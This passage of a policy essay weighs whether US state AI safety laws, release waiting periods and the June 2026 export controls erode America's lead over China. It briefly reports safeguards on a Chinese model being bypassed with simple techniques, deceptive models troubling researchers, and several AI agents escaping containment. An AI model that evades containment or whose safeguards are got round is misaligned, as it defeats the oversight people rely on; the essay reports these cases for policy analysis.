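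New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require a yearly independent audit, making Illinois the first state to require one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

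These laws mostly require testing, writing and reporting, which the largest developers were already doing in some form. California's law has no waiting period, so a developer can publish its report and release its model on the same day. The Illinois audit runs on a fixed schedule rather than with each model release, so it needn't delay a release either. The laws could still slow a developer if the work takes up the time of people needed for the next model, or if lawyers hold a release until the paperwork satisfies them.

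### Alexander's calculation

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that testing would add a thousandth to training costs. He started with two nonprofits that test public models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, and guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same work itself, since a large company pays higher salaries, and he expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. People at AI laboratories suggested 1% for the full burden, and he added another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expected to require outside audits and location checks on chips. That 2% would reduce America's tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times.

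The loss is easier to judge when converted to time. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power, and on that scale a drop from 10 to 9.8 removes 0.9% of the advantage. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. If the advantage is worth only the eight months that CAISI measured, they would shorten it by about two days. Alexander also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten. A burden of 10% would remove about 4% of the advantage, which is two weeks to a month on his figures and ten days on CAISI's.

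The claim that the burden is "too small to matter" depends on frontier training remaining enormously expensive, so his guess about the cost of training matters a great deal. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, the $25 million for testing is 2.5% of that. If staff and delay again make the full burden ten times the cost of testing, it rises to 25%, and about 10% of the lead is lost, which is a little over three weeks of an eight-month lead. The extra costs probably wouldn't grow that much, because a developer needs roughly the same reports whatever it spends on training.

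A larger problem is that money can't always make up for lost time. A company can offset its compliance spending by buying more chips, but it can't recover a week in which its security team was writing to a regulator instead of approving a training run. Alexander's 1% includes delay, but it rests on informal conversations, and he doesn't say how many days his sources had in mind. The best evidence would be a comparison of a developer's training schedule before and after SB 53 came into force in January 2026, though the law's effect would be hard to separate from everything else in a year of such rapid change.

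**Many differing state laws.** Companies object more to the prospect of fifty different state laws than to any single one. If each state added a separate 1% to the cost of training, and none of the work overlapped, training would cost 50% more. That would use up 18% of the advantage, or about six weeks of an eight-month lead. This would be a serious loss, but the three existing laws overlap heavily. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can probably serve all three states with small changes. Costs would add up if states demanded different tests, or if one prohibited what another required, so the objection is strongest against future laws that depart from the present pattern.

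**Legal uncertainty.** A developer may not know what counts as a critical incident or an adequate framework, and may delay a release to be safe. The fines alone give it little reason to wait, since a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, the minimum for these laws to apply. Lawsuits could cost more. These delays should shrink as regulators' first few decisions show companies how strictly they read the law, unless the states keep changing their laws.

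Alexander admits that campaigners who win a small request usually make a larger one. One of the two additions he predicted, outside audits, is now law in Illinois. He replied that even the next round of rules would add only about 1%. That reply doesn't apply to what Amodei and others proposed in 2026, because a waiting period or a power to block training takes time directly and adds little to compliance spending. Alexander's calculation is good evidence about disclosure laws, but it is no reassurance about other kinds of rules. Still, the possibility that a future rule would reduce the lead is a weak reason to reject a present rule that would barely affect it, unless passing the present rule makes the future one much more likely.

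**Small firms.** A fixed cost is hardest on the smallest company that has to pay it. The frontier laws exempt start-ups through a revenue threshold, so this objection applies more to other laws, such as Alexander's example, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. As passed, the act required institutions that use AI in decisions about people to assess the AI every year for discrimination, tell those affected, and let them appeal. He thinks such duties could stop small businesses from adopting AI at all, and that America's advantage in chips wouldn't make up for this. Someone mainly worried about China should therefore object more to Colorado's law than to California's.

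### A 30-day wait before release

Suppose a law made every American developer wait 30 days between finishing a frontier model and releasing it. None of the three states requires this, but 30 days is a realistic length. The federal order of June 2026 provided for voluntary government access up to 30 days before release, and Zuckerberg warned in August against slowing American releases by even a month.

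Thirty days is about 12% of an eight-month lead, 14% of seven months, 25% of four months and 33% of three. The wait would take up a modest share of the lead as estimated in May, and a substantial one if the lowest autumn estimate is right. But these percentages assume that a delayed release sets the whole country back 30 days, when it delays only what customers can use. The developer still has the finished model, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos, and can start work on the next one.

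The difference grows when the rule applies to every model. Suppose American and Chinese developers each complete a new generation every four months, the Americans are eight months ahead, and the Chinese keep the same pace whatever the Americans do. If the Americans must wait 30 days before each release, they can keep working on the next generation during the wait, so every model comes out a month late and the lead in released models stays at about seven months. If they must instead halt development for 30 days in each generation, each halt delays every later model too, and the lead shrinks by about a month per generation.

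| Rule for American developers | Which lead | After 1 generation | After 3 generations | After 8 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 days before each release | Released models | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Wait 30 days before each release | Finished models | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Halt development for 30 days each time | Finished models | 7 months | 5 months | 0 months |

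With the halt, each generation of American models takes five months instead of four, and the Chinese developers catch up after 40 months. If they had started only three months behind, they would catch up after 15 months. Legislators who hear that a rule delays a developer by "a month" should ask whether the developer can keep working during that month, and whether the delay happens once or with every model.

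Actual rules can fall between these two cases. A late release delays user feedback and means a month without sales of the newest model, which leaves less money for chips. If the law bars the company from using the new model internally, more of the wait becomes a halt in development. The waiting period in Amodei's November outline partly has this effect, because it applies to using a new model to improve the next one.

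A review's stated length can also mislead. If reviewers pass nine models in ten after 30 days but hold the tenth for another 120, the average wait is 42 days, but the company that makes the tenth model loses five months. An executive who fears such a delay can reasonably object to a review without a deadline. The objection is weaker if the law limits how long a review can last, or if the company spends the extra 120 days fixing a fault that would have forced it to withdraw the model anyway.

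The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American releases. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post of 1 December, argues that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the gap there would be if American companies slowed. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models in research. It focuses mostly on distillation, since that may contribute a lot and governments and companies could do something about it.

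Delaying a model's release delays distillation, because nobody outside the company can copy a model they can't access. Suppose a delay of *d* days to American releases sets Chinese progress back by a fraction *s* of that time. The American lead in released models then shrinks by *d*(1 − *s*) days, while the lead in finished models grows by *d* × *s* days. If *s* is 0.3, a 30-day delay shortens the lead in released models by 21 days and lengthens the lead in finished models by nine. Nobody has a reliable figure for *s*. If it is close to zero, the simple percentages are right for released models, and if it is higher, the rule reduces that lead by less than they suggest.

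An ordinary wait before release would therefore set the country back by at most about 30 days, and the delay would be in products on the market. That could still matter to a company selling abroad against cheap Chinese models, but it would matter much less to an army or intelligence agency that could use the finished model during the wait.

### China's own rules

Lehane argued that the states' laws burden American developers and not Chinese ones. But Chinese developers also have duties, some of which apply earlier than anything in SB 53. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required training data and output to be true and accurate, and gave developers three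 months to retrain a model that had produced banned content.

Beijing eased these rules before they took effect. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, call for developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy but don't require everything to be true. They also drop the three-month deadline and exempt research, development and internal use that doesn't offer a service to the Chinese public. A public service that can influence opinion still needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. It must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state.

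Under a technical document from February 2024, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample and refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer. The regulator counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, so the process evidently didn't stop companies from launching products.

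In September 2025, Beijing began to require labels on AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI for the first time and has provisions to support research and improve risk monitoring. But the State Council left a general AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, after including one in the two previous years. The government seems to want control over what AI tells its citizens but to be wary of slowing the industry down.

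So American developers aren't the only ones who face regulation. A Chinese company has to satisfy a regulator before it launches a chatbot at home, while under SB 53 an American company can release its model without anyone's approval. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that China does less to make its developers guard against catastrophic misuse. A developer can pass a test of political content without doing much about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

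The narrower claim means that a new American duty has no exact Chinese counterpart, but it doesn't show that American safety laws would use up much of the lead. The loss depends on how much time the duty takes. Beijing's choice in 2023 is a useful example, because it kept its checks on services for the public and exempted research and development. Most of the burden therefore falls on release, where repeated delays don't add up.

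## Deciding whether national security argues for or against a rule

A legislator who knows that a rule would shorten the country's lead by two weeks still doesn't know whether it would make the country less safe. Losing two weeks might matter a great deal or hardly at all, and the rule might prevent a theft or an attack. Whether the lost time outweighs that protection depends on what a government can do with a lead in AI that it couldn't do without one.

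Opponents of a rule can point to four advantages of a lead, and the clearest is in hacking. A model that finds unknown flaws in software lets a government break into an adversary's systems or repair its own, and each flaw is useful only until the other side finds and fixes it. A government therefore benefits from getting such a model five months before its rival, even if the rival then catches up.

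Armed forces could use better models to plan operations and control drones. Amodei had this danger in mind when he wrote that China could dominate democracies militarily. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the use of AI in a variety of military systems, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Abiri traces part of the underlying theory to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because that side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

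The other two advantages are in intelligence and standards. Spy agencies collect more messages and recordings than their analysts can review, and a better model could go through more of them. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits".

Together these advantages support an argument for delaying safety rules, because Congress can pass a safety law next year, but the country may be unable to win back a lead it loses this year. Abiri sums up this policy as "win first, tidy up later". The policy is reasonable if a lost lead is hard to recover and the harm the rule would prevent can be dealt with later.

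### Which lead brings the advantage

Bauschard, who objected that a country can lead in benchmarks and trail in manufacturing, lists a dozen kinds of lead, including cyber defence, use abroad and the ability to fit AI into institutions. For him, a difference in capability matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could not detect the attack, counter it or recover from it. That would be a serious advantage whichever country's model ranked first overall.

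The four advantages depend on different things, so different rules threaten them:

| Advantage | What it mainly depends on | Rule most likely to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyber defence | The best finished model, released or not, and enough chips to run many copies | A halt in training |
| Intelligence | Good models that agencies can run on classified systems | A ban or long delay on government use |
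| Military force | Factories, drones, energy and trained units, as well as models | Limits on military adoption |
| Standards abroad | How many countries and companies use the technology | A delay to release, or a duty that raises prices |

A duty to publish a safety framework barely affects any of them. A waiting period before release mostly affects the last, because an agency can use a finished model before the public gets it. An executive who opposes such a wait would therefore make a stronger case by talking about foreign customers than by warning of Chinese drones.

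Chinese developers also have a good chance of gaining users worldwide, even in the United States, where some companies build on Chinese open-weight models. Arbel and Tokson point out that customers don't always choose the most capable model. They also care about cost, speed and reliability, and Chinese developers are under pressure to make their models use computing power efficiently. Higher-scoring models therefore won't necessarily be more widely used.

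This does little to support the case against a safety law for frontier developers, since relaxing a law that adds perhaps 1% to training costs would hardly make American models as cheap as Chinese ones. A government could instead keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems. But that would also restrict American companies by law, though it would burden those that use AI more than those that build it.

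Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't switch off a copy that an American company had downloaded. The developer could still stop publishing new versions, and it could have hidden a flaw in the model before releasing it. These dangers are good reasons to inspect Chinese models and keep them out of power stations, but speeding up American frontier training wouldn't remove either one.

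### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries compete over AI, and asks whether giving up safety rules would make the winner safer. He finds that three things would have to be true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead that rivals can't quickly close.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, because its supporters expect less drag without rules.
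3. Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri's main evidence on whether a lead can last comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers who take what they know to their next employer.

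Abiri's evidence doesn't show that the United States could slow down without losing ground. The figures end in early 2025, and a smaller percentage gap needn't mean a shorter lead in months, since CAISI still measured an eight-month lead in the spring of 2026. The argument for speed also doesn't require one burst to produce a permanent gap. If every American discovery reaches China after six months, and American developers keep making new ones, the United States can stay six months ahead for years.

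It weakens the argument about timing much more. Winning first and regulating later requires a point at which the lead is safe and the government can start to regulate. If the lead is always short and developers must constantly renew it, that point never comes, and postponing a rule means never adopting it.

Abiri's evidence on how much rules slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut authorisation time by 40%, and firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. Abiri also cites a review of 58 studies which found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation, and California's rules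 on zero-emission cars, which he credits with helping to create Tesla.

The finance and drug examples compare a well-run regulatory process with a slower one. They show that a regulator with money, deadlines and clear requirements can be quick, but not that a regulated company is quicker than an unregulated one. The firms that complete a regulatory sandbox may also have been better businesses already. The environmental evidence is more relevant, but carmakers had years to adapt, and a few weeks can matter in frontier AI.

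One of Abiri's Chinese examples counts against his argument. To show that Chinese developers face rules too, he notes that Baidu had to wait roughly six months to release its chatbot, Ernie Bot, while regulators completed a security assessment. But a delay that long would use up most of the American lead, or all of it on some estimates. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the regulator had standardised the paperwork. He also grants that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. These examples fit his conclusion that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. For disclosure laws such as California's, Alexander's direct estimate of a few days' delay is better evidence than any of these comparisons.

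For the next year or so, Abiri worries mainly about disinformation, and he wants labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how social media platforms rank posts, and legal liability. For one to three years out, he worries about biological weapons, and beyond that about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at strategically important thinking.

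Abiri's discussion of disinformation has little bearing on rules for frontier models, because most of the remedies apply to platforms and a foreign intelligence service can make its fakes with a model that doesn't label them. He says that much of his argument also applies to cyber security but doesn't explain how, although by 2026 hacking had become Washington's main worry about frontier models. His discussion of biological weapons is stronger, because a group with modest means could misuse an American model whether or not America was ahead of China.

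Some people want to race to AGI because they think democracies must get there first to give the technology good values. Abiri replies that a developer without strong safeguards would soon lose control of its model to people who steal or copy it, so being first wouldn't keep it in democratic hands. Others say researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make AI safe. Abiri answers that researchers with full access still struggle with deceptive models, and that research can continue under rules, as it did after biologists paused some genetic experiments and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions. The need for advanced models is also a reason to study each generation properly, which racing makes harder.

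The last argument is that a leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries help everyone, including its rivals. Abiri's reply, which draws on the treaty banning chemical weapons, is his weakest. That treaty bound rival countries too, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one country restrains only itself.

He also concedes that if a year's superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make breakthroughs in defence, giving up some oversight "might prove rational". Whether a lead would do this depends on how governments use it, and the article has little evidence on that.

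### A competition without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is a race. The space race clearly ended with the Moon landing, but weapons development has no such endpoint, and each side eventually acquires the other's advances. A country could win permanently only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials should say so openly if that is what they mean by "winning". *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean.

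Arbel and Tokson's conclusion is more moderate than their title, *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They think American superiority can be "beneficial on the margin", and that governments should weigh it against other benefits and costs, as they do when regulating drugs, cars and power plants. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the benefit is. Even if neither side can win permanently, one may be able to break into the other's power grid for six months.

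Trying to get ahead can also be dangerous in itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The simplest is that the United States might lose a race it helped start. They don't think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence now, but they think it might start if American leaders keep insisting on a race. This is more a judgement about risk than a finding, because Beijing's real intentions are hard to know.

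Their second danger is war. To save time in a crisis, a government might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both expect to win. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that it would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

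This complicates Organski's theory. Even if overwhelming superiority keeps the peace once a country has it, the period just before may be unusually dangerous, because the weaker side can see its chance disappearing.

The last danger is that people lose control of AI. Ignoring safety makes development faster, so a close race favors whoever is least careful. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Schmidt had told Americans in 2021 that they had to win the AI competition with China, so the warning came partly from someone who had supported competing.

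### The case that a lead is decisive

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a permanent strategic advantage, a view Asia Society describes and disputes. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance.

Someone who thinks this has a reply to each of the objections above. Arbel and Tokson see no finish line, but AI that rapidly improves itself could create one, because a lead of a few months might become an overwhelming advantage before anyone could copy it. Abiri expects discoveries to leak, but better security could slow that. Rendall and colleagues fear provoking China, but if China is going to race anyway, holding back makes it more likely to win. The strength of these replies depends mainly on how fast AI improves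 itself, and the acceleration of 2026 makes them more plausible than they were in 2024.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most careful version of this argument in 2024. He wanted a healthy lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it, for example by doing extra work on alignment while AI was improving itself. The US government could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

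Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States reached that position, that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration had shown little interest in alignment. The last objection matters most for domestic rules. A lead gives time for alignment work only if the leading developers slow down at the right moment, and a company has little reason to slow down if it expects its American rivals to carry on. The government would need some legal power to make them all slow down together. The more decisive the first such system would be, the more important it is that it does what its owners want. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a good reason to protect the lead, but not to oppose every rule.

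### Rules that protect security

Some rules protect the lead by making models harder to steal. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. Arbel and Tokson point out that the weights are stored in the networked data centres of private companies, where they are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified facilities. Intruders have breached at least one major AI company and taken proprietary data. Racing makes theft easier if companies save time by doing less security work.

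A simple calculation shows when a security rule is worth its delay. Let *L* be the national lead in months, *d* the delay the rule causes, *p*₀ the chance that China steals the best American model without the rule, and *p*₁ the chance with it. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the rule increases the expected lead when

*(L − d)(1 − p₁) > L(1 − p₀)*

Suppose the lead is eight months, the rule delays development by half a month, and the chance of theft without the rule is 20%. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers that chance below about 15%. With a four-month lead, it would have to lower the chance below about 9%, because the same delay takes up twice the share of the lead. The probabilities are invented, and a thief without the developer's know-how would probably not gain the full lead. But the example shows that a rule can lengthen the expected lead despite the delay, and an executive who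 mentions only the delay leaves this out.

Companies have some reason to protect their model weights even without a law, but the country has more reason to want them protected, because a company whose weights China steals may still keep its lead over American rivals. That difference is a good argument for legally requiring companies to protect their weights.

Other rules deal with threats that a lead over China can't remove. A terrorist group could get help with a biological weapon from an American model. According to a RAND report that Abiri quotes, language models can already give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting at every step towards some known biological agents. Testing for such abilities requires the government, which has classified knowledge of weapons and attacks that companies lack. A Chinese open-weight model could still offer the same help several months later, but officials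 can learn from the test what is coming, and defenders can use the time to fix software or screen orders for dangerous DNA. The lead and the rule support each other here, because a country that is behind can't get this warning by testing its own models.

Incident reports let AI developers learn from each other's accidents. After several AI agents escaped the systems meant to contain them, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that companies' voluntary reports had not been enough and that the country needed mandatory reporting, with power to investigate serious cases. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. Writing a report needn't interrupt training.

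Rendall and colleagues would share some safety knowledge even with China, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Methods for keeping AI under control could be a similar case, but a list of unrepaired software flaws should not be shared.

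The national security argument against a rule is strongest when the rule stops development across the whole American industry without preventing a comparable danger. A court order that halted training over copyright would be an example. A legislator would be right to count the months of lost development as a harm, whatever creators were owed.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government put security ahead of speed in dealing with its own leading AI developers. Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed officials, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough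 to count as "covered".

The order expressly ruled out mandatory licences for new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observed that the benchmark was nevertheless just what a mandatory system would need. Kristian Stout, a scholar wary of licensing, welcomed the order for treating AI as a national security issue without requiring permission for every model. But he warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that the reviews could become gatekeeping and slow innovation.

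Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its toned-down consumer version, Claude Fable 5. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) quotes the directive, which covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from the public altogether. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government then lifted the controls and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

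On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Export controls were an unusual tool for this. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) notes that they have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. The controls took effect quickly here because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, no directive could have recalled them.

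The restrictions lasted 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) judged that such limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The limits on GPT-5.6 mainly delayed its release, since OpenAI still had the model and could keep working. The directive to Anthropic could have done more harm. AI companies use their best models to build the next ones, so barring foreign employees from them could slow research as well as sales. California's SB 53 does neither. The administration had opposed AI regulation for the sake of the race, but in the name of security it imposed a heavier burden than the state laws that companies complained about.

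Whether security was the real reason is disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were more angry with Anthropic for limiting the military use of Claude than frightened by the model. The Pentagon had been trying to label the company a supply chain risk since February. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a launch, which suggests that the concern wasn't only about Anthropic, though that request was much milder than an order that removes a product from the market. Governments can use national security as a pretext just as companies can, and secret criteria make it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have.

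### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in all but name. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he had argued that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps let the government decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. It could in principle have refused, but it knew what might follow. OpenAI then waited for clearance before launching the model broadly, which put it in much the same position as a company that needs a licence.

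Commentators with different politics agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, considered the events of June proof of the de facto involuntary licensing regime it had predicted when Trump signed the order. Just Security argued that the government couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory licence without authority from Congress, and the order cited none. The Commerce Department instead used its existing powers over exports.

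An ordinary licence has published conditions, and an applicant can usually appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the arrangement a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Conner also worries that a president could abuse it by holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election, and that nobody outside would know why.

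This was partly a consequence of the companies' own argument. They had told Washington for years that their models were vital to national security and that their lead was the country's lead. If that is true, the government has a strong reason to decide who may use the models and when. In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary government testing of its models in return for relief from state laws. Fifteen months later it was taking part in a voluntary process. The government could enforce the terms of that process, which were not public. According to RANE, OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become permanent.

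Other companies were also unhappy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some people in it now longed for regulation like Joe Biden's. Conner says that Biden's 2023 order put only two main kinds of requirement on AI and cloud companies, both small by comparison. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, so it could object only to how officials had applied that principle.

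A company can accept that its models matter to security and still ask for a better procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model. One bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would put security testing and independent audits into law. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a dangerous model, but with disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them. Rules like these could still delay a release, but officials who can withdraw a model without notice are a bigger threat to a developer's schedule, so even a company that cares mainly about speed has a reason to want a law.

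## Comparing what the speaker asks for with what the speaker gains

A legislator can check some of an executive's claims about a rule but has to take others on trust. For example, only the developer knows how far ahead its unreleased models are, or how many days its engineers would spend on a new reporting requirement. How much the legislator should believe such claims depends partly on whether the executive would protect the country's lead even if doing so hurt the company.

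Most requests don't show whether an executive cares about security or profit, because a policy that helps both the country and the company would appeal equally to an executive who cared only about one of them. Cases where the company's interests conflicted with the country's are better evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much more. If a "sincere" company is one that would put the national lead first, then

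*new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance that a sincere company acts this way ÷ chance that a self-interested company does)*

Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If 90% of both kinds of company would ask for public money for data centres, the request doesn't change those odds. But if 40% of sincere companies and only 5% of self-interested ones would turn away profitable customers for security reasons, a company that does so is eight times as likely to be sincere as self-interested, which is an 89% probability of sincerity. These numbers are invented, but they show why one decision that loses a company money can be stronger evidence of sincerity than years of speeches.

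### Selling chips to China

The dispute over chip exports is a good test case, because Nvidia and Anthropic both say that America must win but give opposite advice. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that winning the AI competition was imperative for national security and prosperity. His first principle was that the country does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

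Two days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang had told two House committees that if American companies can't sell in China, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei has a protected home market in which to expand its production, technology and standards. He feared a repeat of 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier, and warned against ceding "AI infrastructure leadership to China". Huang also argued against tighter export controls in the same statement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*.

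Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, drew the opposite lesson from 5G in his testimony of December 2025. He said that selling advanced chips to China would fill the gaps in its industry until its companies were strong enough to push American ones out, as had happened with mobile networks. He also doubted that China would stay dependent on American suppliers. He said Beijing's "dual circulation" policy seeks independence from foreign goods while making other countries depend on Chinese ones, so China would buy American chips only until it could do without them.

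Huang, like Smith of Microsoft, measures the lead by adoption abroad, while Chhabra mainly means how far ahead American models are. Selling chips to China could increase adoption but shrink the lead in models. Chhabra also counted adoption abroad as part of the competition, but he wanted other countries to buy American models along with American chips, so his definition includes what Anthropic sells.

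They also disagree about timing. Anthropic cited an estimate that puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. As a rough calculation, if Nvidia makes 100 units a year, Huawei makes four. If Nvidia sold ten units to Chinese customers, China would end up with less computing power only if the sale reduced Huawei's total output by more than ten units. Huawei needs two and a half years to make that many at its present rate.

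Nvidia's argument therefore depends on the long-term effects of selling to China. Over ten years, a Huawei protected from Nvidia's competition might grow many times larger and sell its chips around the world. Preventing that could be worth the early help that Nvidia's sales give Chinese developers. But if Amodei was even roughly right to expect AI smarter than almost everyone by 2027, a chip sold now matters much more than Huawei's exports in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly has more reason to agree with Huang.

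Huang's argument also depends on Huawei growing faster when Nvidia is absent. That is plausible if Huawei has spare capacity and needs customers. If it already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's absence would let it charge more, but it could not make many more chips until it got better chipmaking machines. Chhabra wanted Washington and its allies to restrict those machines as well, which would weaken Huang's objection. Restricting chips while still selling the machines would lead to something closer to the result Huang fears.

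Beijing's behaviour has weakened Nvidia's case. In 2026 Washington allowed some sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling every H200 its licences covered. It took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year. If Beijing is protecting Huawei's home market, Washington can't open that market by issuing licences. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from earlier American controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but lifting the controls now might not restore its trust.

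### What Nvidia stands to gain

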